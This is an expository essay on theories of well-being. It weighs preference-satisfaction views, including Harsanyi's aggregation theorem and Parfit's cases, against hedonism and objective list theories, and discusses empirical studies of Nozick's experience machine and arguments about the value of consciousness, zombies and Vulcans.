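Railton held that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. Any other view, he thought, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, imagines a woman whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. Someone who insisted that these things were still good for her in themselves would seem to be ignoring her entirely.

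How much this helps the preference view depends on how demanding the requirement is. On a strong reading, nothing is good for a person unless she values it. Fanciullo objects that infants, cats and dogs probably can't value anything, though things can surely be good for them. He also imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing and reading but happens not to value enjoyment. On the strong reading, her enjoyment makes her life no better for her than one spent staring at a wall, which is hard to believe. He therefore requires only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing. This is more plausible, but hedonists can easily meet it. So Railton's requirement counts against anyone who says that knowledge benefits people who have no positive feeling about it, but it gives us little reason to think that welfare consists in satisfied preferences rather than pleasure.

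### Measuring preferences with gambles

To add preferences up, we need to know how strong they are as well as how a person ranks them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from a person's choices between gambles if the choices meet four conditions. She must be able to compare any two gambles. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C, and some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to her as B. Finally, if she prefers A to B, she must prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

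Suppose Ruth is deciding how to spend a year. Her options, from most to least preferred, are crewing a sailing ship, teaching, working on a farm and working in an office. We give sailing the number 100 and the office 0, and offer her a choice between teaching for certain and a gamble that leads to either sailing or the office. If she is indifferent when the chance of sailing is 70%, teaching gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. If she is indifferent between the farm and the gamble when the chance of sailing is 20%, the farm gets 20.

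We can use these numbers, called utilities, to predict choices we haven't yet offered her. An even chance of teaching or the office has a utility of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0 = 35, so she should prefer it to the farm. If she doesn't, her choices violate one of the conditions and no such scale fits them.

The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer. If we started with 10 for the office and 60 for sailing, teaching would get 45 and the farm 20, and the predictions would be the same. It is therefore meaningless to say that Ruth values teaching three and a half times as much as the farm. We can meaningfully compare the steps between options, because the ratio of the step from the office to teaching to the step from teaching to sailing is 7 to 3 on both scales.

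### What Harsanyi proved

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that we should add up what is good for different people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave an argument for adding. He considered a fixed group of people and a ranking of gambles according to how good they are for the group as a whole. His aggregation theorem has these premises:

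1. Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The ranking for the group meets them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, they are equally good for the group.

It follows that we can represent the group's ranking by a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If we also assume that a gamble is better for the group whenever it is better for someone and no worse for anyone, all the weights are positive.

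A case with two people shows why the premises lead to a sum. Ruth and Sam will each either get the year they want, which we write as 1, or not get it, which we write as 0. Consider two coin tosses. In the first, both get their year on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only Ruth gets hers on heads and only Sam gets his on tails. Each of them has an even chance either way, so each is indifferent, and by the third premise the tosses are equally good for the group. By the second premise, the value of each toss is the average value of its outcomes. Writing Ruth's result first, we get:

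½W(1,1) + ½W(0,0) = ½W(1,0) + ½W(0,1)

Rearranging this gives:

W(1,1) − W(0,1) = W(1,0) − W(0,0)

So Ruth's getting her year adds the same amount whether or not Sam gets his, which is what adding up means. An egalitarian who thinks the first toss is better because it never leaves one of them behind must reject the second or third premise. The third is more doubtful, since people can be indifferent between gambles that lead to very different degrees of inequality.

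The theorem doesn't fix each person's weight. Suppose one plan gives Ruth 70 and Sam 20, and another gives Ruth 20 and Sam 60. With equal weights, the first plan wins by 90 to 80. If we double Sam's weight, the second wins by 140 to 110. Both rankings satisfy every premise. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* sets out a version with a premise of impartiality, that it makes no difference if people swap places. This gives equal weights, but only once we know which of Sam's situations is as good for him as Ruth's 70 is for her. That is the same problem as comparing Ann's headache with Ben's.

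Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information we have about the people involved. Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This would give us a common unit of happiness, but it would be a poor measure of what Freud gained by staying clear-headed. Measuring everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 instead would give someone who is mildly inclined towards one outcome as much weight as someone who desperately wants another.

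Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the numbers Harsanyi derives from gambles may not be amounts of welfare. Perhaps Ruth chooses a year of teaching over a 60% chance of sailing because she dislikes risk, and the 70 partly measures her caution. If so, Harsanyi has shown that we should add up these numbers, but not that we should add up welfare. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning that the numbers could fail to match. If she is right, Harsanyi did as much as anyone could coherently ask. Her reply is persuasive against critics who have no other scale in mind, but hedonists who think pleasures have definite intensities do have one.

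### Wishes about other people's lives

Many preferences are not about the life of the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants her to recover. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his knowing. If satisfying a person's preferences always benefits that person, her recovery makes his life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

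He considers restricting the theory to preferences about one's own life, and calls the result the Success Theory. It still allows some benefits and harms that people never know about. On this theory, an exile who wanted to be a good parent is worse off if his children's lives go badly because of his mistakes, even if he never hears of it. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for him, because it has nothing to do with how he lived. But the restriction may leave out too much. Heathwood points out that some people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything, and a victory does seem to do them some good.

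Another option is to count only satisfied preferences that the person knows about. This explains why Parfit would benefit if he heard the good news, and why fans benefit from a victory they watch. But it implies that a wife whose husband secretly has an affair is no worse off unless she finds out or the affair affects her in some other way.

The best reply may be to separate the question of what benefits Parfit from the question of what makes the world better. Perhaps the stranger's recovery satisfies a wish that counts, although it does Parfit no good. Tomasik thinks of such preferences as invisible strings, which we break if we secretly read a friend's private diary. However, he worries about counting the same good twice. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and each wants it with a strength of 10. One is a celebrity, and a million admirers each want her to live with a strength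 of 0.01. Her total is 10,010, and the other patient's is 10. Most people would think it unfair to give her the drug because she is popular. To avoid this result, we have to set aside some sincere preferences about the world, and the preference view provides no way to decide which.

### Addiction and counting grass

Parfit's second case is about strong preferences that seem worthless. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have a supply. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, though the desire would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, satisfying it every day for a year adds 3,650. You will regret being an addict, but if this regret subtracts only 500, a theory that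 adds up all your preferences implies that Parfit has made your life better.

One might ignore desires that a person would rather not have. Parfit answers that people in great pain would rather not have their desire for it to stop, so ignoring that desire would imply that their pain isn't bad for them. He prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you took the morning desires into account when you formed that preference. But animals and small children have no preferences about their lives as a whole, and an adult's plan for her life isn't obviously more authoritative than what she wants on a particular day.

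Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Parfit's addict seems to want the drug only in the first sense. If only genuine attraction counts, the injections add nothing to his welfare, and we can still count the preferences of children and animals. This seems the better reply, although it brings the theory closer to hedonism by making it depend on how things seem to the person who wants them.

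The distinction doesn't help with a man Rawls imagined, whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make important discoveries in applied mathematics but still prefers to count grass. He is neither ill nor unaware of what he is missing. A defender of the preference view can accept that counting grass is best for him and say that we are judging his life by other standards, since it is less useful and less admirable than a mathematician's. This is easier to believe if we picture him going eagerly to the park each morning and coming home content.

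In Parfit's other, more troubling example, a man wants above all to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. Such a life might be good for him and terrible for the world, because his victims' preferences outweigh his. His success would still count for something, though, and enough spectators who enjoyed the cruelty could tip the balance. Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy for this reason. He may have been right to, but excluding them means that people's own wants are no longer the final test.

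### Wanting less, and wanting to be badly off

People who can't get what they want may stop wanting it. Preferences that adjust in this way to the available options are called adaptive preferences. Suppose a girl whose family keeps her out of school comes to want only the life open to her, and gets it. On a simple preference theory, her life then goes well, and her family has apparently done her little harm by keeping her at home.

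An example of Parfit's suggests a reply. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will not regret either. If he would be mildly glad he went to the party but very glad he stayed at home, staying at home gives him the better evening. So we have to compare the preferences a person would have in each life she might lead. At home, the girl might satisfy wants worth 10. At school, she might acquire wants worth 35 and satisfy 30 worth, leaving 5 frustrated, for a net total of 25. Her contentment at home doesn't show that staying there was best for her.

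The reply fails with other figures. If school gave her ambitions she mostly could not fulfil, she might satisfy 30 preferences and be frustrated in 25, and the net total of 5 would favour keeping her at home. Defenders can say that the wrong done to her was an injustice, whatever it did to her welfare. Adapting also isn't always regrettable, since a runner who loses a leg and comes to love the piano has done well.

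A person who wants to be badly off raises a logical problem. If this is his only desire and he is badly off, he has what he wants, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so he is. The contradiction disappears when enough of his other preferences are satisfied. Suppose the rest of his life adds 5 and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 3. If the wish is frustrated, his total is 2, so he isn't badly off, which is consistent. The contradiction arises only when the wish is strong enough to determine whether he is badly off. Another reply is that such a wish may be satisfied by degrees. If it is his only desire and contributes −w to his welfare w, then w = −w, so his welfare is 0. But if he strictly wants to be below zero and has no other preferences strong enough to outweigh that wish, there is still no consistent answer, and a preference theorist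 has to say that his welfare is undefined. This is awkward, but hardly a reason to reject the theory for everyone else.

### Changing preferences and creating new ones

Suppose a woman wants for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, but dreads the idea when the day comes. It would be odd to make her jump because she used to want to. R. M. Hare proposed counting only people's preferences about what happens while they have those preferences. But suppose she then spends decades strongly regretting that she didn't jump. Perhaps jumping would have been better for her after all, in which case later wishes about the past count even though earlier wishes about the future don't.

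We also respect what the dead wanted for their remains. One explanation is that the woman wanted to skydive only if she still wanted to when the day came, whereas people don't usually attach that condition to wishes about their burial. Unlike Hare's rule, this explanation is compatible with keeping promises to the dying.

Her preferences changed by themselves, but we can also create preferences deliberately. Christoph Fehige (1998) imagined painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a new, satisfied preference, yet we seem to have done her no good. Fehige concluded that having a satisfied preference is no better than having none, and that having a frustrated one is worse, a view he called antifrustrationism. Peter Singer had considered a similar debit view, on which creating a preference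 is like taking on a debt and satisfying it only pays off the debt.

A life might contain three preferences, of strength 10, 8 and 5, with only the last unsatisfied. Its value is 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 on the ordinary sum but −5 on antifrustrationism, which is worse than the 0 for never having existed. On antifrustrationism, Parfit's drug adds nothing, as it should, and nobody could improve the world by creating billions of minds that intensely want two and two to make four. But nearly every life leaves some wish unsatisfied, so nearly every life would be worse than never existing, if we set aside other people's preferences. Singer saw that the debit view counted against having even a child who would probably be very happy. He didn't settle on that view, and he later became a hedonist.

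Antifrustrationism also makes adaptive preferences harder to deal with. The girl who stays at home and wants little scores 0, but would score at best −5 if she went to school. A person who wanted nothing would do at least as well as she does in either case.

Kate's tree is a persuasive example partly because she doesn't enjoy the tree and may never see it. Suppose instead that a man who has never wanted to hear music hears a string quartet, falls in love with it and gets to hear more for the rest of his life. It is very hard to believe that he is no better off than if he had stayed indifferent. So creating and satisfying a preference seems to add value in some cases but not others, and the difference appears to be whether the person enjoys the thing they wanted. Hedonists can explain this easily. Preference theorists can too if they count only genuine attraction to things the person is aware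 of, but then they must give up the claim that the secret affair harms the wife.

### Preferences without consciousness

Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature. He is willing to give such a preference an extremely small weight, but he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. He notes that we normally speak of preferences only when we have an agent in mind, especially a conscious one.

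Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without any prior list of agents. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, as simple models of a physical world. For any arrangement of cells, s, he asks how likely it is that someone who chose s was trying to maximise a given utility function, u. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

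P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here P(u) is the prior plausibility of the goal u, which is higher for simpler goals, and P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with that goal would pick s. The welfare of s is the average of the values that all possible utility functions assign to the world's history, weighted by these probabilities. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every arrangement at every moment to get the total.

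We can apply the first step to a thermostat. Suppose we initially assign a 1% probability to the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees and 99% to having no goal. Someone with the goal would pick this device half the time, and someone with no goal, choosing at random, would pick it once in a thousand times. The probability of the goal is then 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. The method attributes a definite preference to the thermostat because the goal explains its construction so well.

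Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody could compute his total even in principle, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate it. Another problem is that he adds up every region of the grid, so a brain counts once as a whole and again for each large part that looks almost as purposeful. The numbers also still need a common scale, as Ann's and Ben's did. His formula does show that we can define preferences without mentioning consciousness, though whether such preferences matter is a separate question.

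Railton's requirement suggests that they don't, since nothing compels or attracts a thermostat. Parfit's addict is similar, because he is strongly disposed to seek the drug but finds nothing appealing in it. If his morning desires are worthless for that reason, the goals of any device that feels nothing, however complex, should be worthless too.

Tomasik is less sure. He imagines aliens whose overriding goal is to compute digits of pi, and thinks that if they were conscious, a preference utilitarian would have to give their goal some weight. He is also somewhat inclined to care about alien agents that are not conscious, but not about companies or governments apart from the people in them. He suggests the difference may be that he can more easily imagine himself as the alien. But imagining being the alien means imagining that it has experiences, so his sympathy is probably not evidence about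 aliens that have none.

Restricting the view to conscious beings doesn't turn it into hedonism, because a conscious person can want things outside her own experience. The mother's wish for her son to pass his test, for example, is about him, not about how she will feel.

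## Contact with reality: the experience machine

The mother's wish about her son's driving test raises the question of whether facts outside a person's experience can affect how well her life goes. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tests this by imagining a woman who floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Neuropsychologists can stimulate it so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice. Inside, she doesn't know that she is in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

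In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of one's life, and people forget having made it. Nozick also specified that he was asking whether life on the machine would be the best life there is, or tied for best, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had been in the tank for years would not be brave or cowardly, kind or unkind. Finally, many people want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made. He then imagined further machines to supply what was missing. A transformation machine would turn us into the sort of person we want to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves. He thought we would still object,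 because the machines would be living our lives for us.

### What the case is supposed to prove

We can set the argument out like this:

1. If only experiences affect how well a life goes for the person living it, then two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good for that person, and a life that feels better is better.
2. Most people judge that a life on the machine would be worse for them than a life in reality, even if it felt better.
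3. The best explanation of this judgement is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So experiences are probably not the only things that affect how well a life goes.

The third step is the weak point. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, the fact that most people value something doesn't prove that it is valuable, so the argument works only if nothing else better explains why they refuse the machine.

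The experience machine argument is usually aimed at hedonism, but it applies to any theory on which only experience matters, including one that values the range of experience. A civilisation could put everyone into tanks and programme them so that, between them, people have every valuable type of experience, from the terror of a first parachute jump to the calm of a monk at prayer, without anyone actually jumping or praying. If we distinguish types of experience only by what they are like to have, this civilisation has explored all the valuable ones, and anyone who thinks it has missed something can't hold that only the range of experience matters.

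A defender of the exploration view could count jumping and seeming to jump as different items, but then part of the value would lie outside experience. It seems better to treat a wide range of experience and contact with reality as separate goods.

### Learning that you are already connected

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because of what psychologists call status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they had been on a machine all along. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises for the mistake and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

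Different groups of participants read different descriptions of their life outside the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% would stay connected if they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 50% if they were really millionaires in Monaco, and 59% if life outside was not at all like the life they had known.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% when De Brigard reversed the case. That figure comes from the prison version, where 3 of 24 students chose reality and reality was also far less pleasant. The version in which 59% chose to stay in the machine is a better test, because neither status quo bias nor hedonism explains why the other 41% chose to leave for an unfamiliar life with no promise of more pleasure. Some of them may have been curious or hoped for something better,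 but some probably thought that reality mattered.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that reluctance to leave need not be a bias, since leaving means losing everyone you know. He gave a more varied group in two countries a similar case that put more emphasis on having to start life again, and 71% chose to stay.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the distortions one at a time. He gave each student in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original version, 66 chose reality. About a third of them gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as that the machine might malfunction, and some said that they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers did no better in Löhr's *The experience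 machine and the expertise defense* (2018), where 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the story in such ways, compared with 39% of other people.

In Weijers's most carefully designed version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. He must now choose one to stay in, and he will forget having chosen. About eighty students had to say which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else. 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's case.

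Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, divides this difference of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Tidying up the story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly between the two lives for another 12. If choosing for a stranger matters only because it weakens people's attachment to their present lives, status quo bias explains 24 of the 40 points. Otherwise it may explain only 12. An earlier round, in 2011, also found a 12-point difference when Weijers split Boris's past evenly.

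Status quo bias doesn't explain why 45% chose reality for Boris, because he had no single familiar life to protect. A hedonist would expect nearly everyone to choose the machine. The other 55% aren't necessarily hedonists. As Rowland points out, they may think that contact with reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. The difference between responses to De Brigard's prison and Monaco versions suggests that many people do weigh reality against pleasure.

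Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality and 8 chose the machine. Seven of those 8 seemed either to have ticked the wrong box or to believe that the machine would still be safer or more pleasant.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes another difficulty. If Boris loses nothing by living in reality, anyone who is even slightly unsure of hedonism should choose it for him. But most of Rowland's participants explained that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose. So the study is decent evidence that people give reality some weight, though it can't show how much.

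### Pills, families and a future of pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill in a 2018 study, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a different question, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still has her real job and her real friends. This seems right, but the result bears on another of Nozick's claims, that we want our emotions to fit the facts. The pill would make people happy whatever the facts were. Apparently many people care less about whether their emotions fit the facts than about having real friends.

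Weijers later tested the importance of relationships. He told 140 Americans that they could have a permanent place on a machine, with vastly more enjoyable experiences and improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought it would be best for them to accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and that they would never have contact with them again, whether or not they accepted. Of these, 68% thought it best to accept. Weijers concludes that people care less about reality than about continuing their relationships, even if only in experience.

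The figures would also fit the view that contact with particular people is a large part of what makes reality worth having. Staying outside keeps people in contact with their actual friends in the first version but not in the second, so on this view we should expect more people to accept the machine in the second. Nozick said that we want to share reality with others.

In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis asked participants about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want to achieve. This future lacks friendship, knowledge and achievement, but it also lacks variety, so we can't tell from the result which of these losses people objected to. Someone who valued only the range of experience would reject it too.

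De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine. He adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But these users know that the world is virtual and that other users are real, whereas people in Nozick's tank are mistaken about both their surroundings and the people they seem to meet.

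### Wanting reality, or needing it

Preference theorists can explain the refusal simply. If a woman wants to write a novel, a machine that makes her feel as if she has written one does not satisfy that preference. On Parfit's Success Theory, all of a person's preferences about her own life count, including a wish not to be deceived.

This explanation works only for people who want contact with reality. If a man would rather be on the machine, the preference theory seems to imply that he should plug in. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the case is a problem only for hedonists. Preference theorists can partly answer that once inside, the man will want his wife to be happy and his book to be good, and these wishes will be frustrated because neither the wife nor the book exists. But suppose the technicians first remove all his wishes except those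 about how his experiences feel. The preference theory would then imply that his life on the machine goes very well.

Nozick would disagree, because he held that the connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that we want it because it is important. Parfit describes the same disagreement using the example of deception. Preference theorists say deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while objective list theorists say people don't want it because it is bad for them.

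According to an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being betrayed, manipulated or deprived of liberty. *Hedonism Reconsidered* adds that the theory needs no deeper explanation of why the good things are good. A perfectionist would say that achievement benefits us by perfecting our nature, but a list theorist can say that it benefits us just because it is an achievement.

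One advantage of a list theory is that it can assess different machines separately. Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone the same coordinated illusion, and he found it less objectionable than being alone in the tank. If people could think and choose for themselves on it, two of them could presumably become real friends, and one could prove a real theorem. They would still be wrong about where they were. A list theorist can count the friendship and the proof as good for them and the false beliefs as bad for them.

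The main objection to these theories is that they imply something could benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it, contrary to Railton's requirement. Parfit suggests a compromise in which what is good for us combines something like having knowledge or loving someone with a strong desire for it. Knowledge without any pleasure would then have little or no value, as would pleasure in many other kinds of things.

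The second half of the compromise seems too strong. A prisoner who would otherwise be miserable surely gains something from a pleasant life on the machine, as most of De Brigard's students evidently thought. More plausibly, pleasure is always worth something to the person who has it, and is worth more when it comes from something real. This view would also explain why people disagree about Boris, since it leaves open how much more. Its drawback is that we have to weigh reality against pleasure without a rule, which was Sidgwick's complaint about theories with several ultimate goods.

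### Could the judgement be a habit?

*Hedonism Reconsidered* compares two lives to avoid questions about who would plug in. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, loves other people and enjoys it all. Q has been on an experience machine since birth, and her experiences are copies of P's. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from this, but thinks hedonists can explain why.

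He argues that, because of the paradox of hedonism, we benefit from treating friendship, knowledge and achievement as if they were valuable in themselves. We then keep valuing them in an imaginary case where they bring no extra pleasure. Similarly, someone who has learned never to lie may feel uneasy about a lie that would do only good.

Rowland's equal-happiness case doesn't refute Crisp's explanation, because a habit can persist even after an experimenter tells us that it serves no purpose. But the explanation is so far only a possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* asks what evidence there is that the pleasure friendship brings causes us to think it valuable in itself, and whether this is the only cause. It also notes that one could equally well argue the reverse, that pleasure seems valuable only because it usually leads to things like achievement.

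People's reactions to deception give some reason to doubt the explanation. Nozick describes a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, while his friends secretly laugh at the art, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. The man enjoys his family's love because he thinks it is real. If he learned the truth, he would regret the pleasures he could no longer expect, but he would also think the past twenty years had been worse than he had supposed, even though they had felt just as good as he remembered. A hedonist can call this reaction another effect of habit, but it is what we would expect if the love itself mattered to him.

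Crisp also asks whether physics at Einstein's level would seem so valuable if everyone were as clever as Einstein. Perhaps it would not, and that may be a reason to care less about achievement. But it has no bearing on whether it is bad for a man to have children who only pretend to love him.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we prefer a life like P's because P does some good in the world and Q does none, which is a moral difference and not a difference in welfare. To test this, suppose that the result machine gives the world every novel and discovery that Q thinks she produces. The world then gains as much from Q as from P, but Q still has not written or discovered anything, and her life still seems to lack something. Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman supports a similar point without any machine, since the deceived man can do as much for the world as a businessman whose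 family really loves him.

In both Nozick's and Kagan's examples, however, other people behave badly, and our disapproval of them may affect how we judge the victim's life. An example without wrongdoing is an astronomer who is proud all her life of discovering a planet, when what she saw was a flaw in her telescope that nobody ever notices. It seems somewhat better for her if the planet exists. But this judgement is weaker than the one about the deceived husband, and a hedonist could reject it fairly easily.

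## The value of consciousness apart from pleasure

Suppose a man watching a total eclipse from a cold field is frightened and uncomfortable throughout, but says afterwards that he wouldn't have missed it. He might mean that it is good simply to be conscious, but then an hour in a waiting room would have been just as good. He might mean that awe is good in itself, in which case a second eclipse that awed him as much would be just as good. Or he might be glad to have found out what an eclipse is like, in which case the second one would add much less. On each reading, something in the experience matters besides its pleasantness.

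### Experience itself

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) argued that death can be bad for us only because it deprives us of what is good in life. Some of these goods, such as perception, desire, activity and thought, are so general that they make up human life. He noted that people widely regard them as great benefits, although they make misery possible as well as happiness. Nagel thought that if we set aside everything in a person's experience that makes her life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive", and that this extra value "is supplied by experience itself".

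Suppose a woman's pleasures next year will total 40 and her pains 50. A hedonist would say the year's value for her is −10. If experience itself adds 20, the year's value for her is 10. Nagel allowed that enough misery could outweigh this added value, as it would here if her pains totaled 70.

In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel describes a similar case. God tells you that the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, though never terrible, and offers to remove your consciousness while your body carries on as before. Kriegel would refuse, and he thinks refusing is rational. Many people would probably agree, but not necessarily for Nagel's reason. They may want to see how their children turn out, which requires consciousness, so a preference theorist can explain the refusal too.

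A better test would remove the children and everything else. Andrew Lee imagined a creature alone in the universe whose whole experience is a pain. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, makes the pain very mild. If the pain subtracts 1 and experience itself adds 20, the creature is much better off than if it felt nothing, which is hard to believe. Nagel could answer that this creature does not think, act or want anything, but that would mean the added value comes from thought, activity and desire rather than from consciousness itself.

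### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves and functions exactly as a person does but has no conscious experience. Kriegel imagines God announcing that you will become one tomorrow, permanently. In compensation, the zombie will live for 900 years, own a magnificent art collection and write a book that transforms philosophy. If you care only about your own welfare, this is little comfort. The devil then threatens to destroy the zombie after a week or two and put an exact replica in its place, and you have no reason to mind. Kriegel concludes that a zombie's life can't be good or bad for the zombie, and he considers five explanations:

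1. Only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare.
2. Only experiences affect welfare, but some matter for reasons other than pleasantness.
3. Welfare depends on experiences and on organic wholes that combine an experience with something else, such as enjoyment with the achievement enjoyed.
4. Welfare depends on experiences and on other things, such as achievements, that become good for a person when she experiences them in the right way.
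5. Only conscious beings have any level of welfare, whatever welfare consists in.

Kriegel uses an example to compare organic wholes with his fourth explanation. Suppose that Shakespeare enjoys writing *Troilus and Cressida*, and that the enjoyment alone is worth 10 units to him, the play alone is worth nothing to him, and the two together are worth 18. A salesman who enjoys writing spam just as much gets only 10. On the organic-whole theory, the extra 8 belongs to the combination and to neither of its parts, which Kriegel finds mysterious. He prefers to say that the play itself becomes worth 8 to Shakespeare once he enjoys writing it. Gwen Bradford objects that if great plays have some special feature that enjoyment only unlocks, it is unclear why they do a zombie no good. Kriegel admits he owes an explanation, but he still finds his view the least uncomfortable option.

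According to the fifth explanation, a zombie has no level of welfare, while a person whose good and bad experiences cancel out has a welfare level of zero. However, as Kriegel points out, we usually decide who can have welfare by first deciding what welfare is, so this explanation probably depends on one of the others.

One could also argue that zombies have welfare. Bradford would much rather become a zombie than die, provided the zombie finished her projects. Kriegel seems right to reply that it would be just as good if a colleague finished them, so she values the completed work rather than the zombie's life.

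The zombie case tells us little about whether consciousness has value apart from pleasure, because a zombie lacks both. We may also misjudge the loss. Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's objection to comparing zombification with losing colour vision. A zombie can still tell red from green and respond to music. If we dread becoming one because we imagine losing such abilities, our dread is not evidence about the value of consciousness.

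### Vulcans

David Chalmers separated consciousness from pleasure by imagining Vulcans, creatures that see, hear and think consciously but have no positive or negative feelings. Kriegel thinks you would be greatly relieved if God offered to make you a Vulcan instead of a zombie. A hedonist should be indifferent, since neither has any pleasures or pains. Kriegel concedes that we may feel relieved only because we fail to vividly imagine a life in which nothing feels good or bad.

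Chalmers would let a runaway trolley kill five zombies to save one human, but he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies replies that destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, although nothing is good or bad for a rainforest from its own point of view. He also warns that it is easy to imagine Vulcans wrongly. Mr Spock, the *Star Trek* character who inspired them, has some feelings. A motorcyclist completely numbed by an anaesthetic can still be pleased that he survived his crash, but a Vulcan couldn't feel even that pleasure.

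Smithies argues that Vulcans have no moral status, meaning that they don't matter morally for their own sake:

1. A being has moral status only if its life can go well or badly for it.
2. A being's life can go well or badly for it only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
3. Such attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure or displeasure.
4. Vulcans can't feel pleasure or displeasure, so they have no moral status.

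The second premise is a version of Railton's requirement that a person's good must be able to engage her. Smithies supports it with the Blob, an imagined creature that drifts along the ocean floor, sees things and has thoughts such as "that is red". It doesn't care whether red things are present, or whether it goes on existing. Moving something red closer wouldn't benefit it, and it is hard to see what would. The Blob is a strong case against the view that consciousness is good for everyone who has it.

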